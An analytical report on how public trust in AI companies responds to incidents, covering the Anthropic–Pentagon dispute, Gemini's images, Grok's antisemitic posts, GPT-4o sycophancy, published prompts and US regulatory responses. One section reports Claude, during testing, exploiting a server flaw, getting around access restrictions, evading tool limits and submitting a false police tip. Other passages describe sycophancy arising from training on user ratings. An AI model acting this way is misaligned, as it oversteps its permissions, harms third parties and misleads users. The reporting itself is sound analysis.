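Anthropic is a useful comparison because its biggest controversy was about a position the company took, not an answer from Claude. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded broader military access to Claude and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Donald Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and the company lost the contract on 27 February. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon.

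Three months later, Anthropic came 15th in the Harris ranking, with a one-point gap between the parties, while OpenAI came 68th. The ranking doesn't show that the public rewarded Anthropic for its stand, because The Harris Poll (2026) collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, and most people probably gave theirs before the contract ended. Anthropic was also new to the ranking that year, so there is no earlier score to compare (The Washington Times, 2026). And Harris asks people to rate only companies they know, which in Anthropic's case excludes most of the country.

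Polls about the dispute itself found a wide gap between the parties. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters conducted from 8 to 12 March. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. The split was 78% to 4% among Democrats and 14% to 62% among Republicans. If Harris had collected its ratings a month later, Anthropic's one-point gap might have been much larger.

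Republicans had seemed less certain two weeks earlier. In a poll on 25 February for the technology think tank ITIF (2026), 44% of the Republicans who knew about the dispute thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security, and 39% called it government overreach. Positions may have hardened once the government acted. But the later survey also named Hegseth in its question, which may have encouraged Republicans to side with a cabinet member from their own party.

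The dispute changed what some people did. US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day on 28 February, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country that weekend, and its downloads on 1 March were 69% higher than the day before. But Claude had already risen from 131st place at the end of January and spent most of February in the top 20, so the dispute added to a rise that was under way. 9to5Mac reported that Claude's time at the top was brief.

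Online opinion turned against OpenAI more than it turned towards Anthropic. Digiday quotes positivity scores out of 100 from Pulsar, a firm that analyses online conversation. Between 20 February and 4 March, Anthropic's score rose 2.7 points to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell 6.2 points to 49.3. People who post about a Pentagon contract are unusually political, so the general public's views probably changed less.

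Among these cases, the clearest quick reaction from users was to a company's position, and OpenAI's change in standing between the parties is hard to explain by anything its models wrote. This is some evidence that the public actions of companies and their owners affect opinion more than their chatbots' answers do. But the comparison is uneven, because the president and the defense secretary turned Anthropic's position into national news, and few chatbot answers get that much publicity. Even with that publicity, Anthropic gained only 1.4 points of net trust over the year to April 2026. In March and April, just after its app had topped the charts, 73% of American adults still had no opinion of the company.

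## Whether apologies, explanations and disclosures restore trust

If people judge AI companies partly by their actions, a company's response to an incident should matter. The company can apologise, deny intent, explain the cause, withdraw the product or publish the product's instructions. It can also disclose a fault before anyone else finds it. Researchers have studied most of these responses, but mainly with people and organisations outside AI.

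### What crisis research predicts

The communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, the best-known guide to responding to a crisis. Coombs argues that people look for someone to blame in a crisis, and that an organisation should match its response to how much they blame it. People blame an organisation little if it was itself a victim, for instance of sabotage, somewhat more for an accident, and most for harm it could have prevented or knowingly risked. A victim can point to the culprit, and an excuse may be enough after an accident, but Coombs recommends an apology and compensation for preventable harm. Earlier crises of the same kind increase the blame, so an excuse that worked once may fail the next time.

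Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, studied whether apologies and denials work differently depending on the kind of trust that was damaged. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing a wrong tax return in an earlier job. In one version, the accusation was that the accountant didn't know the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In another, it was that the accountant broke them on purpose, a failure of integrity. An apology restored more trust after the accusation of incompetence, and a denial restored more after the accusation of dishonesty. A likely reason is that competent people make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage, while a single dishonest act looks like a sign of character and an apology confirms that it happened.

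Coombs's and Kim's advice about the worst accusations seems to conflict largely because the charges differ in certainty. Coombs recommends apologising when blame is greatest, but his advice is for an organisation that people already hold responsible, whereas the accountant in Kim's study was only accused. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues showed participants later evidence. An earlier apology had served the accountant better than a denial when the evidence proved guilt, and the denial had served better when it proved innocence. Denying intent is therefore risky if later evidence could contradict the denial.

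Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) tested which parts of an apology matter in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*. In one experiment, 333 adults imagined hiring an accountant who had understated a client's income and apologised. They learned which of six elements the apology contained: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, a promise not to do it again, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. In another, 422 students read apologies containing one to six of these elements. Apologies with more elements got better ratings. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most and asking for forgiveness least. Participants were less willing to accept any apology if the accountant had cheated than if he had not known the rules.

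Other experiments have compared organisations that reveal their own crises with organisations whose crises are exposed by journalists. Researchers call self-disclosure "stealing thunder", and participants usually find the organisation more credible when it reveals the crisis first. In all these experiments, participants judged strangers or unfamiliar companies, often invented ones, minutes after hearing about them, whereas people judging Google or Elon Musk can draw on opinions formed over years.

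### Error or intent

An incident about neutrality is hard to respond to because people disagree about whether it was a failure of competence or of integrity. Google's post about Gemini's pictures followed the advice for a failure of competence. Raghavan called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong", said Google was sorry that the feature "didn't work well" and described two faults in the tuning. He also denied the charge against Google's integrity, writing, "This wasn't what we intended."

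Google's apology was fairly complete for people who thought the company had blundered, but those who thought it disliked white people could take its account of the tuning as a confession and ignore the denial. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith attempt that had gone wrong.

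Google's position was also awkward to explain. It had wanted diverse pictures but not Black Nazi soldiers, so neither a full denial nor a full confession would have been true. Raghavan defended the aim and apologised for the result, which was probably honest but offered nothing to conservatives who objected to the aim.

xAI made the case for error more bluntly. In August 2025 its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote to members of Congress about Grok's praise of Hitler. According to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, she called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". An update had switched on old instructions, she wrote, and the underlying model, which she described as built for neutrality, was unaffected. The House members she was answering had asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in the model's training. Another letter from lawmakers,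 the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), asked whether xAI planned any version of Grok for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

Lim's letter partly won over at least one critic. Tom Suozzi, a Democrat who had led the House letter, said he was encouraged by the thorough response, though he also warned about slanted and bigoted outputs. Senator Jacky Rosen, also a Democrat, was still angry later that year. She told a hearing that xAI had failed to answer any of the questions in a letter she had led, according to her office's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*. Two politicians are not much evidence, but their reactions are consistent with the idea that detailed answers help restore trust and that silence damages it.

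xAI gave three explanations in six months, blaming an employee in February, an unauthorised change in May and an unintended update in July. If Coombs is right about the effect of past crises, people would have found each explanation harder to accept than the one before, even if all three were true.

Grok made things worse by generating a competing explanation. On 8 July, while the posts were still appearing, a user asked it why it was being antisemitic, and it replied that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". xAI published its full explanation four days later. Until then, apart from a short post by Musk, the most quotable explanation was Grok's, which pointed to the owner's intentions although the chatbot had no reliable information about the cause.

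### What the companies admitted and changed

This section compares what four companies admitted, explained, changed and opened to outside checking after five incidents. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them far too much. This fault, which researchers call sycophancy, was not political.

| Incident | What the company admitted | Cause it gave | What it changed | What outsiders could check |
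|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Tay, 2016 | Not foreseeing the attack | Users' coordinated abuse | Took Tay offline | Almost nothing |
| Google, Gemini's pictures, 2024 | Inaccurate and offensive results | Two faults in tuning | Paused pictures of people | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, April 2025 | Launching despite testers' doubts | Changes to training that rewarded agreement | Restored the old version, promised that bad behaviour could block a launch | Almost nothing |
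| xAI, "white genocide", May 2025 | A breach of its own rules | An unauthorised change to the prompt | Promised review of changes and constant monitoring | Published prompts |
| xAI, praise of Hitler, July 2025 | "Horrific behavior" | Old instructions revived by an update | Removed the code, added tests | The new prompt and the lines it blamed |

Microsoft first presented itself as a victim. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay. A day later Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack. He apologised for a failure of competence but denied that the tweets reflected Microsoft's values, saying they "do not represent who we are or what we stand for". Journalists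 mostly accepted this account. Lee also promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident it could anticipate such abuse, but Microsoft released it again within a week, and that release failed too.

OpenAI gave the fullest admission of the four, but only in its second post. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company "fell short", but the programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". A longer post followed on 2 May. Willison (2025) was "delighted" with it and compared it to the reports engineers write after a system fails.

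The longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company went wrong. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to score the model's answers during training. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Managers launched it anyway, which OpenAI called "the wrong call".

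That last admission is convincing because it makes the company look worse. OpenAI disclosed that its own people had noticed something and that managers had overruled them, when it could have described the episode as a fault that no test had caught. Raghavan's post about Gemini makes no such admission, although the employees who spoke to Solana said that colleagues had warned of too much diversity before the launch. If they were right, Google left out what people who wanted it to take responsibility would most have wanted to hear.

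OpenAI had an easier task, however. Neither political party had a stake in whether ChatGPT flattered people, so few critics suspected a political motive. A sceptic could still suspect a commercial motive, since flattered users may come back more often, and outsiders had no test results or user ratings to rule that out.

xAI promised the most and soon had to show whether it could deliver. In May 2025 it said that it would publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out what was missing, namely how an unauthorised person had got such access and why nobody had noticed at first. Less than eight weeks later, within hours of the July update, Polish users noticed that Grok was swearing about politicians, according to 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a documentary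 about the incident. xAI did not turn off Grok's replies until 3:13 p.m. the next day in California.

xAI then apologised emphatically, writing, "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced" (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*). But xAI had already promised better safeguards in May, so people had reason to discount another such promise. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, had defended Musk earlier that year when many other Jewish organisations would not. Its chief executive said that removing the worst posts was helpful but that xAI "absolutely must do more".

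Little is known about how far any of these responses restored trust. The trust polls are too infrequent and too general to separate the effect of an apology from that of the incident that prompted it. Researchers also do not appear to have surveyed the same people before an AI incident, after it, and again after the company's response.

### Whether published prompts let outsiders verify anything

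*Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies did not. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and apps since August 2024, with a record of changes. xAI has published its prompts since May 2025 and posts them on the code-sharing site GitHub.

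A public record of changes lets people see what a company did after an incident, and when. In mid-July 2025, xAI tried to stop Grok from looking up Musk's opinions by adding an instruction that anyone could read. It required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Willison linked to the change on the day he reported xAI's explanation. But an explanation can't restore the trust of people who never come across it. The 80,000 Hours documentary, made after weeks of research, said that xAI never officially explained those searches.

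Outsiders can't tell from a published prompt whether it is complete. xAI blamed the Hitler posts on several lines in Grok's prompt, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and didn't find it. xAI was copying its prompts to the public site by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each one automatically as it went into use.

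Willison found that Anthropic's published prompts are also incomplete, because they omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, such as web search. Those descriptions are less likely to affect neutrality than a line about politics, but readers have to trust the company about whether anything else is missing.

Researchers could partly check whether a public chatbot runs only its published prompt. For example, they could ask 200 political questions, many times each, of both the chatbot and the same model running only that prompt. If the two sets of answers differ by far more than chance would explain, the chatbot may have some other instruction. The test would not reveal that instruction, and a different model version or a live web search could produce the same gap.

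A published prompt won't reveal a slant that a company deliberately built into its model through the ratings used in training. When xAI announced that it would publish its prompts, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that the move might be good or might be "transparency theater". She wanted companies to disclose whenever they adjust a model by hand because of a news story, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision, and to keep records that would let auditors trace an output back to its cause.

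Her proposal fits the disputes about Grok better than publishing prompts does, because the question after each incident was who had ordered what. But it depends on companies reporting their own political adjustments. When prompts are published, an outsider can sometimes catch a lie, for instance by getting the chatbot to repeat an instruction that isn't on the public list. Publishing them can also lead to unwelcome news coverage that a company with a hidden prompt would avoid. xAI was in the news on 7 July, the day before the worst posts, because people had read its new instruction about "politically incorrect" claims.

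### Published rules and the cost of refusing

Some companies have gone further and published general rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should take an objective point of view by default and present the significant opinions on a contested question fairly, without inventing balance where the evidence is one-sided. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Under the current version, from January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and usually keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself.

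Such rules help most when people argue over whether an output was a mistake or intended. If a company has said in advance what its model should do, people can compare a viral output with the rule. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could show that the update broke its existing standard. Google had no such document to point to in February 2024. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, but only after Gemini had refused such requests, so critics had good reason to think he was making up the rule in response.

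The GPT-4o episode also shows the weakness of published rules, because the model broke one that was in force. OpenAI admitted that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that it needed better tests of whether its models follow them. A rule can show only whether the company intended an output. Someone who thinks that balance on a particular question is itself a political choice will dislike the rule as much as the output, and can cite the rule as written evidence of that choice.

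Making a model refuse requests is the quickest way to answer criticism. Google switched off all pictures of people in Gemini, which ended the false images of soldiers and popes but also blocked harmless pictures, such as a family picnic. One of the two faults Raghavan described was that the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests, so the ban temporarily added to those refusals. It makes sense as an emergency measure because it stops the harm while engineers look for the cause, and a ban on all pictures of people favours no group.

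A permanent policy of refusing, like the one Gemini followed in the later Brookings test, has greater drawbacks. It protects Google, because people seldom share screenshots of polite refusals, but it doesn't help voters who want to know the arguments. A company has little incentive to count these users, since most of them close the window and look elsewhere.

Refusals can also become incidents, as happened with the Trump poem and America.gov. Giving both sides' arguments avoids this problem, but the company may then face complaints about how well the model argued each side.

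### When the machine apologises

Chatbots and robots can also apologise for their own failures, and researchers have tested these apologies more often than apologies from the companies that make them. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies published between 2020 and 2023. Early experiments, mostly with service robots, found that an apology could repair trust after a failure, but the effects were mixed. In one case, the apology made people like the machine again but did not fully restore their belief that it was intelligent. The timing of the apology and the kind of person receiving it also seemed to matter. The studies differ so much in method that it is hard to compare different kinds of apology.

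Liking a machine is different from thinking it capable, and the difference matters for neutrality. A charming apology from a chatbot might make users less annoyed about a slanted answer without giving them any reason to expect a fairer one next time. Harland and colleagues argue that a good apology should also inform people, so that they can adjust their trust to what the system can do. Too much trust is a failure, as is too little. By that standard, an apology that restored confidence in a still-biased model would do harm.

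A robot that drops a cup and says sorry is also a simpler case than a chatbot accused of bias, because people can see that the robot dropped the cup. A chatbot will often apologise if a user insists that it was wrong, even if it wasn't, and its apology is partly random, like its other replies. 80,000 Hours recounts that on 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler when users baited it, and called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. Neither reply could commit xAI to anything. That evening Grok's account posted that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech", and xAI later used the same account for its formal apology. Some readers must have been unsure whether the product or the company was speaking.

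There is less evidence about apologies by the makers of AI. In the experiment with the retailer Qualtronics, the company apologised for its offensive advertisement in every version, so the results don't show how participants would have reacted without an apology. The accountant experiments did vary the response but involved no AI. Applying them to Google or xAI requires assuming that people judge a company with a chatbot roughly as they judge a person applying for a job. People do seem to apply social habits to machines, but that doesn't establish that they forgive a company for its machine in the same way. None of these experiments involved political loyalty.

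### Anthropic reports its own model

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during testing and internal use. The account is a useful example of a company trying to disclose faults before others did, although the actions did not involve bias or occur in conversations with the public.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude: it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency, and it judged that the actions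 had "minimal real-world impact".

One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It filled in the form as if it might have information about a real killing. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later.

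The police objected to the delay of more than two months as well as to the tip. The delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice what Claude had done and the time it then took to tell the police. Slow detection suggests that the company wasn't watching its model closely enough, while slow reporting would suggest that it put its own timetable ahead of the people affected. The second fault is closer to a failure of integrity and, if the accountant experiments apply here, harder to repair with an apology.

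Anthropic also lost part of the advantage of speaking first. It had decided not to name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems. But CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gave the police's account before Anthropic's report came out. By that evening, Landymore (2026) had published *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. The police statement said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", which makes the description "minimal real-world impact" harder to accept, even though nobody acted on the tip.

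The research on stealing thunder doesn't settle whether disclosure was wise, because those experiments compare a company that reveals a fault with one that journalists expose. A company can often say nothing instead, and the fault may never be found. If outsiders have a 50% chance of finding it, disclosure does less damage on average as long as being caught hiding the fault is more than twice as damaging as disclosing it. If they have a 1% chance, being caught must be more than 100 times as damaging. The Philadelphia tip was sitting in a spam folder and the police didn't know it existed, so the chance of discovery was probably low.

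On that narrow calculation, Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing the tip, so the disclosure is somewhat better evidence of good faith than a confession made under pressure. But the company had other reasons for disclosing it. It owed the police an explanation regardless of publicity, it was already reporting more serious incidents, and staff who know about a hidden fault can leak it. Over several years, the benefit of a reputation for candour may also outweigh the harm from any one story.

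Disclosing incidents can also make a company look worse than competitors that disclose less. Suppose two companies' models each misbehave 20 times in a year. One company reports all 20 cases. The other reports none, and journalists discover two. Anyone who counts news stories will conclude that the first company's models are ten times worse. Fortune presented the Philadelphia case as the latest in a series of AI models acting in unintended ways, and mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. A reader could easily have taken the companies named to be the worst offenders, although the selection partly reflected which companies had disclosed their incidents.

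Self-disclosure also leaves the company in control of the evidence. Anthropic chose which cases to describe and graded their severity itself. In its September account of more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic released a full transcript of one test so that other researchers could build on its analysis or dispute it. The October report gave less detail about each case, for the sake of the organisations involved, so readers had to take more of it on trust. The Philadelphia case was an exception, because the police could find the tip in their own records.

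## How incidents turn into rules and oversight

A company usually decides how much the public learns about an incident, but governments can require it to disclose more and can write rules for future models. Gemini's pictures led to such rules in the United States 17 months later, under a new president.

### From Gemini's pictures to a purchasing rule

On 23 July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order limiting which large language models federal agencies may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples of what he wanted to stop. One "major AI model", evidently Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender"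 anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Trump's order states as fact that Gemini's pictures resulted from training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. Neither Google's explanation nor what its employees told Solana describes anyone weighing the two and choosing diversity. The order gives no figures for how often models do such things. Its three examples are all complaints from the right, and they don't include Grok's praise of Hitler 15 days before Trump signed the order.

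Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model gives truthful answers to factual questions and indicates when the answers are uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means that the model is a nonpartisan tool and its developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The exception for judgments users can see makes the second principle partly a disclosure rule, because a seller can comply by revealing the system prompt or other documents behind a slant.

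The White House budget office had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lists four things that agencies must request from every seller:

- its policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary document, known as a card, about the model, the wider system or the data
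- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

Large developers commonly publish the first three, so a seller could meet the minimum without testing for political slant. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, the training steps that affect accuracy, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, which Vought says could, for example, use pairs of prompts on political topics.

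If this guidance had existed in February 2024, the four required items would probably not have revealed that Gemini rewrote requests for pictures. The optional ones might have, since they cover instructions to the model. The best-known incident in the order involved pictures, but the binding terms that resulted apply to models that produce natural-language responses. For image generators, Vought tells agencies to use the guidance "where practicable".

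A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and have to pay to remove the model. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited, because it only requires information and doesn't ban any particular model. The law firm also notes that the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its terms can change products the public uses.

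Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) told staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, but a more permanent rule may replace it. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes a standard contract clause that the government proposed in June 2026. The clause forbids contractors to embed partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, and the quoted passage has no exception for judgments that users requested or could see. It may therefore bar companies from selling openly slanted models, which the executive order allows.

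The guidance has also drawn criticism for weak enforcement. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the goal of nonpartisan AI but objects that sellers evaluate themselves. An earlier budget office memo requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but the new memo does not mention this requirement. She also complains that reports of bad answers go to the seller. This complaint is only partly fair, because Vought tells agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations, though members of the public who use a government chatbot do not get one.

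Her strongest evidence is Grok. A coalition that included her organisation told the budget office that Grok violated the executive order, citing its "white genocide" replies and its Holocaust denial talking points. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform that more than 3 million people can access. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, or before extending them, so Grok could stay in use without those terms until about March 2027.

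### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In the 2025 order, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. Less than a year later, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading business practices, proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that would treat some political steering of chatbots as consumer deception. Both of the commission's members voted on 1 July to publish the proposal, and the public had until 31 July to comment.

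The commissioners were following another of Trump's orders, from December 2025, which told them to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". To do that, they first had to argue that altering the outputs can deceive consumers. Under the Commission's 1983 policy, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The draft applies this test roughly as follows:

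1. The company has claimed, openly or by implication, that its model tries to give the best answer it can. The draft quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Consumers reasonably believe this and trust the answers.
3. The company deliberately steers the model towards some other aim. Ordinary errors don't count, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, if they result from the limits of the technology.
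4. The other aim matters to consumers, who might have used the product differently had they known about it.
5. The company has not disclosed the aim prominently. A line in the terms of service is not enough. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) advises that companies would have to repeat the disclosure.

IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes the Commission as accepting that someone might prefer an entertaining answer to a true one. The company's motive makes no difference under the draft, so steering for profit would count as much as steering for politics.

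Gemini's pictures don't fit this test neatly. Google deliberately steered Gemini towards diversity, but it could call the pictures of Black Nazi soldiers an error. The steering was most clearly intentional in a request for a picture of an auto mechanic, but that request had no single accurate picture for the steering to suppress.

The instruction users found in Grok in February 2025, to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, fits much better. Somebody wrote it on purpose, it concerned factual questions, and users learned of it only by getting Grok to reveal it. If a company gave such an instruction while selling its chatbot as truth-seeking, the Commission would have a fairly strong case. But in their examples, the commissioners worry about a developer correcting what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts, or pursuing "so-called 'equity'".

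As far as anyone can tell, the theory would miss most of the slant that researchers have measured, because slant that comes from web text and raters' preferences is not deliberate. The Commission would at least find intent easier to prove than other outsiders would, because it can compel a company to hand over internal documents.

The part about state law has little to do with viral outputs. The commissioners argue that a law like Colorado's, which addresses discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, may push companies to distort their systems. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejects the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations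 ask the Commission to withdraw the proposal.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would only describe how the Commission reads the law, and the Commission would still have to persuade a court to accept that reading in an actual case.

### The objections and the best reply

Szóka and his colleagues at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argue that the Commission can't judge whether a chatbot is objective without judging what it says. The First Amendment generally protects speech that does more than propose a sale. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court wrote that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". The Commission took a similar position in 2004, when its chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. He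 said there was no way to do so without evaluating the news.

They also argue that most of the marketing the draft quotes is puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague to prove false. OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard" to make its systems more reliable is a good example. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 2020 to dismiss a claim by PragerU, a conservative media organisation, that YouTube had broken its promises about free expression.

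The evidence about consumers is thin. An Anthropic report found that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude, and the draft concludes from this that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues reply that people may skip checking because they are busy or lazy. The figure may also miss anyone who closed Claude and checked with a search engine. Neither explanation would show that users believe the model is politically neutral.

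*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF* (2026) objects that developers have no unaltered model to return to. A model that has only been pre-trained is of little use, and every step that makes it useful involves human choices about what a good answer is. The title of ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes the same point.

The three groups would object even to a general rule against hidden ideology, but they also think the examples show that the proposal is partisan, because the commissioners name only causes associated with the left. The groups warn that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of vaccines or climate science. They accept that the government may choose what it buys, so their objection applies less strongly to the purchasing rule. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* describes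 the proposal as part of a pattern, citing the Commission's February 2026 warning to Apple News that its choice of stories could deceive users.

The best reply comes from Moriarty (2026), another critic of the proposal and a former adviser to a Democratic chair of the Commission. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty points out that the legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' outputs, so a company could make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked, provided it did not claim otherwise.

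One of TechFreedom's own examples supports this distinction. The publisher Agora advertised a book about diabetes by promising that its programme had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of the programme was about diet. A court held Agora responsible for that claim without ruling on the book's medical theories. Similarly, if a company says it never tells its model to favour a politician, the Commission could check that statement against the system prompt without deciding which answers about the politician were fair.

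This reply only works for specific claims. The draft relies heavily on implied claims, and Moriarty notes that the draft comes close to assuming that every AI company implicitly promises an unslanted product. If selling a chatbot implies that promise, there is almost no difference between regulating the advertisement and regulating the answers. The Commission once rejected a similar theory that selling a product implies it is safe, because the theory would have expanded the idea of deception "virtually without limits".

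I think only a narrow version of the proposal is defensible. Even that version could put companies that publish detailed neutrality rules at greater risk than competitors that publish nothing, because a regulator can check the published claims.

Supporters want to extend the theory. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the foreign policy think tank FDD, asks the Commission to make companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile states. A model can rely on such media without anyone at the company steering it to, so the proposal would drop the requirement of intent that limits the draft.

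### Actions over particular outputs

Other officials have acted on single answers. In July 2025, Missouri's then attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which someone asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records about how they shape their chatbots' answers. The Commission proposed a similar theory a year later.

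The evidence of slant was very weak. It consisted of one question, apparently one response from each chatbot, and a ranking that has no correct order. The chatbot that refused to answer seems to have been Microsoft's Copilot, but Microsoft still got a letter from a prosecutor asking it to explain itself, as did companies whose chatbots had answered.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta for defamation in April 2025 after learning from a screenshot that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Whether he took part in the riot is a question of fact, so a court could have decided the case without defining neutrality.

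Under the settlement that August, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on reducing political bias in its AI. A false statement about one man thus gave him some influence over how a chatbot treats politics in general, though the lawsuit had not measured the chatbot's political slant. The threat of losing in court may not explain the settlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge had rejected a similar claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host, partly because the journalist who got the false answer had not believed it. Meta also had other reasons to want good relations with conservatives that year.

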